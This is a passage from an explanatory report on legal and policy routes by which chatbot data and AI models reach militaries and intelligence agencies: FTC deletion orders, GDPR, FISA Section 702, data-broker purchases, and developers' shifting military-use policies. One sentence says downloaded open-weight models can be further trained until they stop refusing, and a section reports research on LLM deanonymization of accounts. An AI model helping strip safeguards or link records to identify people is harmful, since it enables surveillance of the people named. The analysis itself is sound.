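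The FTC announced a settlement in January 2021 and finalized it in May. Everalbum had to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, the facial data it had taken from users who hadn't consented, and any models or algorithms developed even partly with users' photos. It paid no fine. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, called the deletion a course correction, because earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms that got much of their value from wrongly obtained data.

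Campaigners could easily read too much into the case. The FTC objected to what Everalbum had told its users about face recognition and about deleting their photos, not to its marketing the software to the military. Under the FTC's reasoning, Everalbum could have sold the software to any army if it had clearly asked users for permission. The company settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced it to delete its models.

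Deletion did Everalbum relatively little harm, because it had closed the Ever app in August 2020 and said that a face recognition model it released the following month used no Ever users' data. A similar order would be much harder on a chatbot developer. Each new version of its models may build on an older one, so an order covering everything developed "in part" with wrongly used chats could take in most of its products. The FTC has used the remedy again, for example in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data, but is not known to have used it against a leading chatbot developer. Such an order also binds only the company, not its customers, so it might not reach model weights that a government already holds on its own computers.

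### Purpose limitation in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars them from later processing it in ways incompatible with those purposes, a principle called purpose limitation. In a 2013 joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of wording that is usually too vague to count as specific. Chatbot companies now use similar wording.

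OpenAI explains in its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) that it uses chats to make its models more accurate, more capable and safer. It relies on "legitimate interests" for this, rather than consent. This legal ground allows a company to process personal data if its need outweighs the interests of the people affected. Google relies on the same ground for Gemini. Consent would be a harder standard to meet, since the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that a box ticked in advance doesn't count as consent. People have a right to object when a company uses their data on the ground of legitimate interests.

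To decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one, a company has to consider:

- how closely the two purposes are linked
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the user
- how sensitive the data is
- the possible consequences for the people the data is about
- safeguards such as encryption or removing names

If a company gave a German user's chats to an army, the disclosure would do badly on nearly all of the test's factors, because getting help with a letter has little to do with military intelligence and the consequences could be severe. Training a model on the same chats with the names removed does much better, since it is unlikely to affect the user much. The test considers consequences for the people in the data, so it gives little weight to harm to a family living near a target, which is the harm that matters most in the case for refusing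 military sales.

Two European rulings bear on whether improving a product justifies using personal data. In July 2023, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice accepted that product improvement could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could outweigh the interests of users whose activity Meta tracked on other websites and apps. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta had announced the training and let people object. That ruling may carry less weight for chatbot conversations, because it came in fast-track proceedings and people expect less privacy for public posts than for a chat about back pain.

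### The exemptions for defence and national security

The GDPR doesn't apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and national security is the main example. An army's own handling of intelligence data is therefore largely exempt. The exclusion doesn't extend automatically to companies. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that EU law still applied to a British law that made telecoms companies hand bulk data to the intelligence agencies, because the companies were the ones processing and transmitting the data. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company that gave chats to the German army would have to justify its own part in the transfer. EU countries can pass laws that limit GDPR rights for defence reasons, but an American statute doesn't qualify.

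The EU's AI Act has a broader exemption for AI systems that companies supply, or armies use, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the organisation involved is public or private. A European counterpart of ChatGPT Mil would qualify. If the army lent the system to a civilian agency for ordinary work, the Act would apply to that use.

The exemption applies to AI systems, so a general-purpose model that also runs a public chatbot is still subject to the Act's rules for such models. Its developer must publish a summary of the training content, and the European Commission's template includes a question on whether that content included users' interactions with the model. The duty began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. As with California's AB 2013, users can learn from the summary what kind of data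 went into a model, but the developer doesn't have to name the model's buyers.

### Whether "improving our services" covers an army

On the wording alone, the companies would probably win. SpaceXSI's "for any purpose" clearly covers military use, and a military version of Claude or Gemini easily counts as another product or a new service. Dana's best argument is against OpenAI. She could say that "our Services" means the ones she uses, which don't include ChatGPT Mil.

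OpenAI would have a strong reply. It told her it would train the models behind ChatGPT on her chats, and it did. These clauses limit what the company does with chats, and it does nothing further with them when it licenses a finished model to the Pentagon. The reply would fail if the company used consumer chats in a separate round of training for the military version, because it would then be using her chats to build a product for an army. Outsiders don't know whether any developer has done this.

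Under US consumer law, Dana could instead argue that the company misled her by not mentioning the Pentagon. She would have to persuade the FTC that reasonable users care who buys the model. People moved to Claude after the Pentagon dispute, which is some evidence that users care.

European law gives users a better argument, but its strength depends on whether the company trained its model before or after finding a military customer. A company that trained a model in 2023 and found a military customer in 2025 can say that the sale came later and involved no personal data. As Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier showed with their example of the psychiatric patients, EU data protection law may then not apply to the sale. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, made that defence less certain in December 2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't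 automatically anonymous, and that regulators should check whether someone could extract people's data from it. The defence is weaker still if the company trained the model after signing a military contract. Supplying armed forces was by then one of the company's purposes in training models, and it should specify any purpose it knows about when it collects the chats.

No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the question. The most likely test is a complaint from a European user, who can file it with her national data protection authority free of charge and without showing that she lost anything.

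## What governments can buy or compel without a developer's agreement

Even if a chatbot company banned every military use in its terms and honored the ban, the US government could still obtain some of its users' chats with a legal demand. Agencies could also buy other records about the same people from firms that made no such commitment. A company's decision about whom to sell its models to has little effect on either method.

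### Legal demands for a user's records

Police need less legal authority to find out who owns a chatbot account than to read its chats. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) gives US authorities account information only with a subpoena, a court order or a warrant, and chats only with a warrant "or equivalent". Intelligence investigators have separate powers, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) describes each year. The table combines OpenAI's policy, ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) and the general law.

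| Demand | Who approves it | What a chatbot company would hand over | Whether the user finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency, usually without a judge | Account details and records of use, but not chats | Usually, unless the law or a court forbids the company to say |
| Search warrant | A judge, who must find probable cause (good factual grounds) to expect evidence of a crime | Chats, files and account details | Usually, unless a court forbids it |
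| National security letter | An FBI official, without a judge | Subscriber details and some records of use, but not chats | Rarely, because the FBI can impose a gag |
| Individual FISA order | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Chats, including future ones | Only if the government uses the material against the user in a legal case |
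| Section 702 directive | The same court approves the programme each year, and the agencies choose the targets | Chats of a foreigner abroad | Only if the government uses the material against the user in a legal case |

The information the FBI seeks with a national security letter only has to be relevant to a counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation. The FBI can't use the letter to get the text of a chat, but can use it to identify the person behind an account, which is often what an investigator needs first.

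FISA also lets the government demand business records. For most investigations that began after March 2020, this power covers only transport firms, hotels, storage companies and vehicle rental, so it is of little use against a chatbot company. Agencies can still use the older, broader version for earlier cases. ODNI reports that three business records orders in 2025, aimed at only three targets, collected 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers.

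OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses their data, unless the law prohibits it. That promise mostly helps users in ordinary police investigations, because national security demands usually come with a ban on telling the user. The government must notify people if it intends to use FISA material against them in court, and it did so in six criminal cases in 2025. None of the notices it gave from 2023 to 2025 involved Section 702, the FISA power with by far the most targets.

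### What a company can do when a demand arrives

A company can't lawfully refuse a valid demand, but it can make sure beforehand that it has little to hand over. The messaging service Signal, for example, encrypts messages so that only the people in the conversation can read them. When a grand jury subpoenaed Signal in October 2026, it handed over only the dates the user created the account and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

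A chatbot company can't easily copy this, because its model has to read a message to answer it. The company can delete the message soon afterwards, but an agency may already have asked it to preserve the data. At an agency's request, OpenAI will preserve an account's data for 90 days and then for another 90. If Dana deleted her chats during that time, OpenAI would still have them, and she might not know about the request.

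OpenAI may hand over data without a legal order in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It decides case by case, so a stricter company could choose differently.

### Section 702

Section 702 of FISA lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. Every year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the surveillance court their procedures for choosing targets and handling what they collect. Once the court approves, the agencies can direct companies to supply the communications of the accounts they select. The director's office estimates 349,823 targets for 2025, about a fifth more than the year before. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collects much of this material, so Section 702 is the most direct legal way for the military to obtain a company's user data.

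In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a company that must help to include almost any service provider with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications, apart from places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. In testimony, Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center, described the result as "a dizzying range of U.S. companies and organizations". A company that stores millions of people's chats very probably qualifies.

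The agencies may not target Dana, an American in Ohio, but they do collect Americans' emails with people who are targets. The FBI can then search the collection for an American's name without a warrant. Dana is less exposed when she uses a chatbot, because no one else in the conversation could be a target. An agency reading a foreign target's chats would find Dana there mainly if the target had pasted in something she wrote.

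The FBI made 7,413 searches for Americans' communications in 2025, compared with 119,383 in 2022. The main dispute in Congress is whether it should need a warrant for these searches. *Section 702*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that it should not, because the government needs no warrant to read what it already lawfully holds, just as the FBI can get a suspect's tax returns from the tax authority. The surveillance court has agreed four times. The tax comparison is imperfect because taxpayers know they are sending their returns to the government, while Dana doesn't know an agency has collected her email.

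Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it, but collection has continued because the law keeps existing orders in force until they run out. In March, the surveillance court reportedly approved another year of collection. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of that approval.

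Some commentators wondered whether companies might use the lapse of Section 702 to stop cooperating. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court can still order a company to comply and hold it in contempt if it doesn't. In 2008, the court ruled that directives issued under an expired predecessor of Section 702 remained binding. If Congress doesn't act before the current approval ends, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause.

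Supporters of Section 702 want Congress to renew it before the new Congress begins in January. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants a vote before January because he expects the next Congress to insist on "a very different 702". On 12 November, the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. Negotiators had not decided whether to include it by 18 November, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* still described the question as open on 4 December.

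### From a prayer app to the military

An agency that buys data needs none of these approvals. The best-known purchase came to light in November 2020, when the news site Motherboard traced location records from Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, to the US military. The records moved in four steps:

1. A user let the app see the phone's location, which it needed for prayer times and the direction of Mecca.
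2. The app contained code from a data broker, X-Mode, which paid developers according to how many users they had. The code sent X-Mode the phone's coordinates and the time.
3. X-Mode combined these records with those from hundreds of other apps and sold them to customers that included defence contractors.
4. The contractors supplied the military.

Motherboard also reported that U.S. Special Operations Command had bought access to Locate X, a Babel Street tool that searches location data gathered from apps. The command said it used the tool for missions overseas. Just Security and many later accounts say the command bought the prayer app's data. But Motherboard treated the app's data and Locate X as separate streams, so Locate X may not have contained the app's records.

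After the story appeared, Muslim Pro said it would stop supplying X-Mode, and Apple and Google told developers to remove the broker's code. Muslim Pro's refusal cut off the supply from one app, but only after journalists had exposed the trade, and the military had many other sellers. Just Security cites reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency receives location data aggregated from smartphones, including phones in the United States, and that several branches of the military have bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

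Chatbot companies' promises not to sell personal data protect users better against government purchases from data brokers than against the sale of a model. If a company keeps such a promise, brokers shouldn't have its users' chats to sell. The promise doesn't cover other companies' apps, such as Dana's weather app.

### Carpenter, Chatrie and the argument about buying

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and the government normally needs a warrant to search someone's private papers. For decades courts held that this protection didn't extend to information people had given a third party such as a bank. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of phone-tower records about Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, under a court order that required less than probable cause. The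 Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to obtain seven days or more of such records because they reveal so much about a person's life.

The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. Police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia got a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. After narrowing the list, they obtained the names of three people, including Okello Chatrie. An appeals court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in two hours of data he had voluntarily shared with Google. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the data was a search. The decision doesn't ban such requests, as Macdonald (2026) explains in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*. Justice Elena Kagan compared location data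 to emails, photographs and documents, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court limits use of 'geofence warrants' amid cellphone data privacy concerns* (2026). That comparison could easily cover conversations with an AI, such as a chat about back pain.

Agencies hold that neither ruling applies when they buy data, because in both cases the government compelled a company to produce records, whereas a broker sells willingly. Agencies also treat the data as publicly available, since other customers can buy it. *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* (Bang and Gallagher, 2026) traces that position to a 2022 intelligence report, which also conceded that bought data "can be misused to pry into private lives".

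The Court's reasoning in *Carpenter* weighs against the agencies' view that they can buy location records without a warrant. The Court was concerned with how much the records reveal, and they reveal just as much when an agency pays for them. Almost no private citizen would buy the movements of a million phones, so calling the records "publicly available" overstates how accessible they are. But the Court hasn't ruled on purchased records, and until it does, the agencies can act on their own reading.

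That reading makes a company's willingness to refuse more important. The government can buy Dana's location records if a company will sell them, but otherwise it needs a judge's approval. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars phone and email providers from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government. But it doesn't cover most brokers, and how far it covers chatbot companies is unsettled.

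### Rules on bought data

In 2024, ODNI issued a policy framework for intelligence agencies' purchase and use of commercially available information. It calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data, such as limits on access, written justifications and the removal of Americans' details. According to Just Security, the framework doesn't list location data as sensitive. The agency that wants to use a dataset judges its sensitivity, based on whether it contains a "substantial" amount of identifying information about Americans or shows the pattern of some Americans' lives over a long period. The agency then chooses which protections to apply.

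President Biden added rules on the use of AI in national security later in 2024, and President Trump rescinded them on 5 June 2026. Trump's replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, requires the use of AI to be consistent with civil liberties and privacy law, but leaves the details to a policy framework that was due in September 2026. It is unclear whether the administration has issued the framework. Even a strict version would probably not stop agencies from buying data, because requiring them to obey privacy law adds little if the law permits the purchase.

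Congress came closest to closing the gap with the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have barred federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with votes from both parties, but the Senate never took it up. Scott backs two newer bills. One is the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, and the other is the Government Surveillance Reform Act. Either would restrict both data purchases from brokers and warrantless searches of Section 702 material for Americans' communications. Campaigners have linked the two issues because Congress must eventually deal with Section 702 but can ignore data brokers indefinitely.

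### What language models add

Intelligence agencies combined bought datasets long before chatbots existed. The older software mostly matched records that shared an identifier. It could link a person's weather app data to their phone account if both contained the same phone number, but it had trouble linking records that had nothing obvious in common.

A language model can also use the content and style of texts to link records. Suppose a broker's file shows a phone that is on one street at night and at a hospital during working hours. Someone complains anonymously on a nurses' forum about a boiler that broke in March, and a public court file in the same county contains a tenant's complaint about a boiler. The three records share no name or number. A model given all three could suggest that they concern the same person and explain why, and a program could repeat this for everyone else in the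 broker's file.

Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues measured this ability in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) by trying to match pseudonymous online accounts with other profiles of the same people. In their best result, the software correctly matched 68% of the people, and nine in ten of the matches it offered were right. The best older method found almost no correct matches at that level of accuracy. Earlier, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) asked language models to guess personal facts, such as home city and income, from people's Reddit posts. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time.

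If Lermen and Paleka's rates held for a million accounts, the software would name 680,000 people correctly and about 76,000 wrongly. The rates would probably be worse with so many candidates, although models have improved. Someone wrongly named might end up on a watchlist or face extra questions at the border. Just Security cites a study in which five language models overestimated their chances of being right by 20% to 60%, so an analyst couldn't rely on a model's stated confidence to catch the errors.

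A developer can forbid customers from using its models this way, as Anthropic tried to do for bulk data on Americans. But the task doesn't need a special military model, and an agency could download an open-weight model instead, so a ban would at most make the work slower or less accurate.

### Users outside the United States

A trade official in Berlin who uses the same chatbot as Dana has much less protection under US law. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't cover foreigners abroad, and under Section 702 no judge reviews the decision to target her. US intelligence agencies need only expect to obtain foreign intelligence, which by law includes information related to US foreign affairs, so her draft of a negotiating position could qualify. Most foreign users don't interest these agencies, but she can't know whether she does. Executive Order 12333, the president's general rules for the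 intelligence agencies, also lets them collect communications overseas without going to the surveillance court.

Existing and proposed US restrictions do little to protect people outside the United States. Campaigners want a warrant requirement for searches of Section 702 material, but it would apply only to Americans' communications. The 2024 framework for intelligence agencies' use of commercial data measures sensitivity by how much a dataset reveals about Americans, so a file on the movements of Germans might get no extra protection. The Federal Trade Commission's 2024 order against X-Mode and its successor barred them from selling sensitive location data, but it doesn't cover data collected abroad and used by federal agencies for national security.

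European law gives the official some protection. OpenAI serves most European users through an Irish company, which requires an order from an Irish judge before it gives Irish authorities any data. It generally expects other governments to make their requests through Ireland. But the CLOUD Act, a US law passed in 2018, lets American authorities demand records that a US company controls, even if they are stored abroad. If OpenAI's American company can access the official's chats, the Irish arrangement may not protect them from a US court order.

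The EU's Court of Justice struck down an earlier agreement on data transfers to the United States in 2020, partly because of Section 702. Its replacement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, relies on an executive order from President Biden that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and gives Europeans a way to complain. The order was still in force in March 2026, when Irion doubted in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?* (2026) that the current administration was observing it. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress, so the official's main protection in US law depends on who is president.

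## How companies have rewritten their military-use rules since 2018

AI developers put rules against military use in a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with their models, or in a statement of principles. They can drop such a rule by editing a web page. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all revised their policies or principles to accommodate military customers, and each had new defence work within a year and a half of doing so.

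| Developer and date | Earlier rule | Later rule | How the public learned | Defence work that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "military and warfare" | No using the service to "develop or use weapons" | A news site noticed the deletion | Sales through Microsoft and Palantir after seven months, its own Pentagon contract after 17 |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | No weapons design, "battlefield management" or tracking people without consent | The same, with exceptions for selected government agencies | Company announcement | Sales through contractors by the end of the year, its own Pentagon contract after 13 months |
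| Meta, November 2024 | No "military, warfare, nuclear industries" | The same, with an exception for US agencies and their contractors | Company announcement | Partners named at once |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons and no surveillance of certain kinds | "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" | Reporters noticed the deletion | Pentagon contract after five months |

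### Google's pledge on weapons

Google adopted its rule in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage. It let the Maven contract lapse, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of applications that Google would "not pursue". According to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*, the list covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose" was to injure people or directly help someone injure them. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) notes that the list also covered certain surveillance systems and technologies that undermine human rights.

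This left room for a lot of military work. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon a joint cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion, according to Toh and Ayoub. A data centre's principal purpose is not to cause injury, even if officers may use it to plan a strike.

On 4 February 2025, two weeks after President Trump took office, Google removed the promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance from its AI principles. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) used screenshots of the old page to identify what had been deleted. When reporters asked about the change, Google sent them a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development". The post didn't mention the dropped promises, according to Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025).

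SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes the replacement wording, which promises human oversight and due diligence but rules out no application. Google's stated reason, the defence of democracies, is serious, but Google could have given it in 2018 too. By 2025 Russia had invaded Ukraine, rivals had started selling to the military and Washington had a new administration. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

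### OpenAI's move from a ban to an approval process

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the military ban in an unannounced rewrite of the policy. In the change log of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the entry for 10 January 2024 records only that the company updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance".

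OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that a principle such as "Don't harm others" is easier to remember and apply. He later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it planned to build with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so making the rules easier to follow was at most part of the reason for the change.

OpenAI's old wording, on a plain reading, would have barred it from working with DARPA to protect software against hackers, because DARPA is a military agency. OpenAI could have fixed this by making an exception for defensive cybersecurity and keeping the rest of the ban. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that a rule about "weapons" leaves room to support the command systems around them.

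In August 2024, Microsoft and Palantir agreed to offer AI services centred on OpenAI's GPT-4 to defence and intelligence agencies on classified systems, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI announced its own Pentagon pilot in June 2025.

The rules for ordinary users have meanwhile become stricter. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October 2025, ban "weapons development, procurement, or use", including conventional weapons, and national security or intelligence work "without our review and approval". The version in force since 20 November 2026 keeps both bans, extends the approval rule to law enforcement and allows OpenAI to grant partners exceptions case by case. Consumer ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Approved military customers work under separate terms, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms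 that permissions in existing agreements still apply.

This makes it hard to tell from the public policy what a military customer may do. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for technology that lets commanders direct swarms of drones. Toh and Ayoub found that one successful entry, led by the software company Applied Intuition, planned to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for machines. OpenAI may have approved an exception to its weapons ban, or it may think that translating a commander's speech isn't weapons use.

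In July 2026 OpenAI published the principles it uses to decide on requests for military use. They rule out supporting mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions made without "appropriate human judgment and accountability", and uses that evade the law or oversight. But OpenAI doesn't exclude offensive military operations, and it describes uses related to targeting as "not categorically disallowed". The principles don't require people to approve every action a system takes, as long as people decide in advance what type of target it may engage, where and for how long.

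In one respect, the principles are broader than the clauses OpenAI has published from its Pentagon contract. The clauses protect "U.S. persons and nationals", while the principles cover surveillance of anyone within a government's jurisdiction, including an undocumented immigrant in Ohio. Neither covers a German in Berlin whom a US agency is watching.

OpenAI compares the process to common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent for the next. It promises to share the precedents within the company and to communicate any change to the principles directly. Outsiders would therefore learn if OpenAI rewrote a principle, but might never learn of a decision that interpreted one more loosely. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), OpenAI and Pentagon officials gave an informal assurance that they didn't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, but the "all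 lawful uses" terms don't hold them to that.

OpenAI gave better notice in 2026 than in 2024. It logged the latest revision on 21 October, a month before it took effect, and published a short summary. Users can also fill in a form to hear about updates.

### Anthropic's exceptions for governments

In 2024 Anthropic publicly announced that it had written exceptions to its usage restrictions into contracts with "carefully selected government agencies", allowing them to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, spotting covert influence campaigns and warning of possible military action in time for diplomacy. All its other restrictions stayed in place, including those on designing or using weapons. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower-risk tier in Anthropic's safety framework.

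By the end of 2024, Anthropic was offering Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies through government contractors, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. By February 2026, Amodei was listing operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses, and Claude was running inside Maven. The exceptions to Anthropic's usage policy had apparently grown well beyond intelligence analysis, but people reading the policy could not have followed the change.

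Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) forbade customers to use Claude for "battlefield management applications". The current version keeps that ban and also forbids software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". In identical wording, both versions allow Anthropic to sign contracts that adapt the restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the safeguards adequate. Claude's work in Maven therefore did not necessarily break the policy. The two red lines that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon in 2026 limited how far it would adapt the rules.

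The current version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026. The archiving service ConductAtlas had captured the text by 21 October, so readers had at least three weeks' notice. Anthropic also offers to email people when the policy changes. It added a sentence saying that the policy doesn't categorically exclude any industry, which presumably includes the arms industry as long as it follows the listed rules.

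Elon Musk's xAI has no known ban on military use, and by March 2026 the Pentagon had certified the company's Grok model for classified systems. Microsoft has been a large military supplier for years. In 2018 the US Army gave it a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented reality headsets, which Toh and Ayoub say never produced an effective prototype. Microsoft's main role in this history is reselling another company's models.

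### The Pentagon's use of OpenAI models through Microsoft

The Pentagon was reportedly testing OpenAI's models in 2023, when OpenAI still banned military use. Unnamed sources told Wired that the Pentagon had experimented with Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on its own cloud. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* summarises Wired's investigation, published in March 2026.

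Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms. It didn't say when the Pentagon gained access, but noted that the government didn't approve the service for top secret work until 2025. The evidence for the testing comes from anonymous sources, but Microsoft has confirmed the arrangement that would have allowed it.

OpenAI licensed its models to Microsoft, which sold access to them under its own rules. OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" therefore applied to its direct customers but not to Microsoft's. Nobody may have broken a rule, but anyone who read OpenAI's policy in 2023 would naturally have concluded that armies couldn't use its models.

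OpenAI could have closed this gap with a clause requiring Microsoft to impose the same ban on its customers. It may not have had the bargaining power, since Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and it may not have wanted to. In 2023 The Intercept asked OpenAI whether it would enforce the ban, and the company wouldn't say.

Both developers have since written rules about intermediaries. Anthropic applies its usage policy to customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and authorised resellers. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required companies to get its approval before giving others direct access to its models. Because existing agreements still apply, the new rule may not affect Microsoft.

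The Azure case shows that a user who wants to avoid helping the military can't rely on a developer's refusal unless its resellers have to refuse too. Dana could have chosen ChatGPT in 2023 because of the ban, and her chats could still have been used to train a model that Microsoft was free to sell to the Pentagon.

### Models that anyone can download

Meta's ban had a different weakness. When a customer uses a model over a network, every request passes through the developer's or reseller's computers, so that company can log requests, block some of them and close the account. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so a customer can download them once and run them on a computer with no internet connection, where Meta can't monitor or block their use.

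A model with 13 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 26 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Meta doesn't see what people ask such a copy, and a skilled user can train it further until it stops refusing requests.

Meta's only remaining control is the licence, which includes its acceptable use policy. To enforce it, Meta would have to find out about a forbidden use, identify the user and persuade a court that has power over that user. This can work against an American defence contractor, which employs lawyers and wants to avoid lawsuits, but it is close to useless against a foreign army.

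On 4 November 2024 Meta announced that US agencies working on defence and national security, and their contractors, could use Llama. Its policy still banned everyone else from using the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries". The contractors and suppliers include Lockheed Martin, Booz Allen, Palantir and Anduril, according to Deccan Herald. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the company now backed "responsible and ethical uses" of the technology. The announcement came three days after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama for military use, according to *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* (Assaad, 2024).

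If that report was right, Meta's ban kept out law-abiding American contractors but did not stop researchers working for a rival army. This supports the exception, but it is stronger evidence that a licence can't be relied on to prevent military use of an open-weight model. Assaad argues that the exception creates a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama. An independent programmer who improves the software for a hospital and shares the improvement may also be improving it for a weapons company.

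Meta could restore the full ban in the licence for its next model, but an army that had downloaded Llama would still have its copy.

### How long the refusals lasted

Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. Meta's blanket ban lasted about 16 months, counting from the release of Llama 2 in July 2023. OpenAI's ban was in force in 2023 and gone by 10 January 2024, but its log doesn't show when the ban began.

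These figures make the refusals look firmer than they were, because a company gives up little by banning military use before the military wants to buy. A better measure is what each company did once the military was interested. OpenAI already had a project with DARPA in mind when it deleted its ban, and Meta announced its exception and its partners together. Google turned down business in 2018 when, under heavy pressure from its staff, it chose not to renew the Maven contract. Anthropic lost its military contracts in 2026 because it held to two limits, and it was still excluded in December.

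Google and Anthropic both refused particular uses, whereas OpenAI and Meta had banned military use altogether. Narrow refusals may last longer because they cost less in lost sales, or because people inside the company had fought over them, while OpenAI's ban was one item in a long list. Four companies are too few to tell. They are also unrepresentative, because reporters write about a ban when a company drops it, but not about a small developer that has quietly turned down armies for years.

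All four also worked in the same market, and from 2025 the same administration urged them on. Their record is good evidence of what leading American developers do when a large military customer wants their models. It is much weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had no such customer, or if its users would leave over a contract.

### What would bind a company

A usage policy is a poor way to make a promise to the public. It binds the developer's customers, and a military customer isn't going to sue the developer for allowing too much. Users, civilians near a target and others who care about a ban on military use usually have no right to enforce it. A company's refusal is binding only if someone outside its management can block or penalize a change to it.

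Users could enforce a company's promise about military use if the company put it in its terms of service and tied it to their data. For example, the company might promise never to train a model for a defence customer on chats sent while the promise is in force. It could then drop the promise for future chats but would still be bound by it for old ones. The FTC took a similar view of old data in the Gateway Learning case. Users would still need a remedy worth suing for, such as a fixed payment, because terms like Anthropic's cap most claims at a small sum.

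A company could also write the refusal into its articles of incorporation, so that executives couldn't drop it without a shareholder vote. That would prevent a quiet edit like OpenAI's in 2024, but shareholders who wanted Pentagon money could still vote to remove the refusal. Or the company could sign a contract with an outside body, such as a campaign group, that gives it the right to sue. None of the leading developers is known to have done this for military use.

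Legislation would bind all of these companies at once. OpenAI supports legislation on some of the riskiest military uses, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). During the dispute over the Pentagon contract, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody should need to "rely on trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*.

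A simpler safeguard for user data is not to train on it. A company that has never trained on a user's chats can't sell an army a model that learned from them, however often it rewrites its usage policy. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train on user chats, with some exceptions.

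## The 2026 Pentagon contracts: Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's terms

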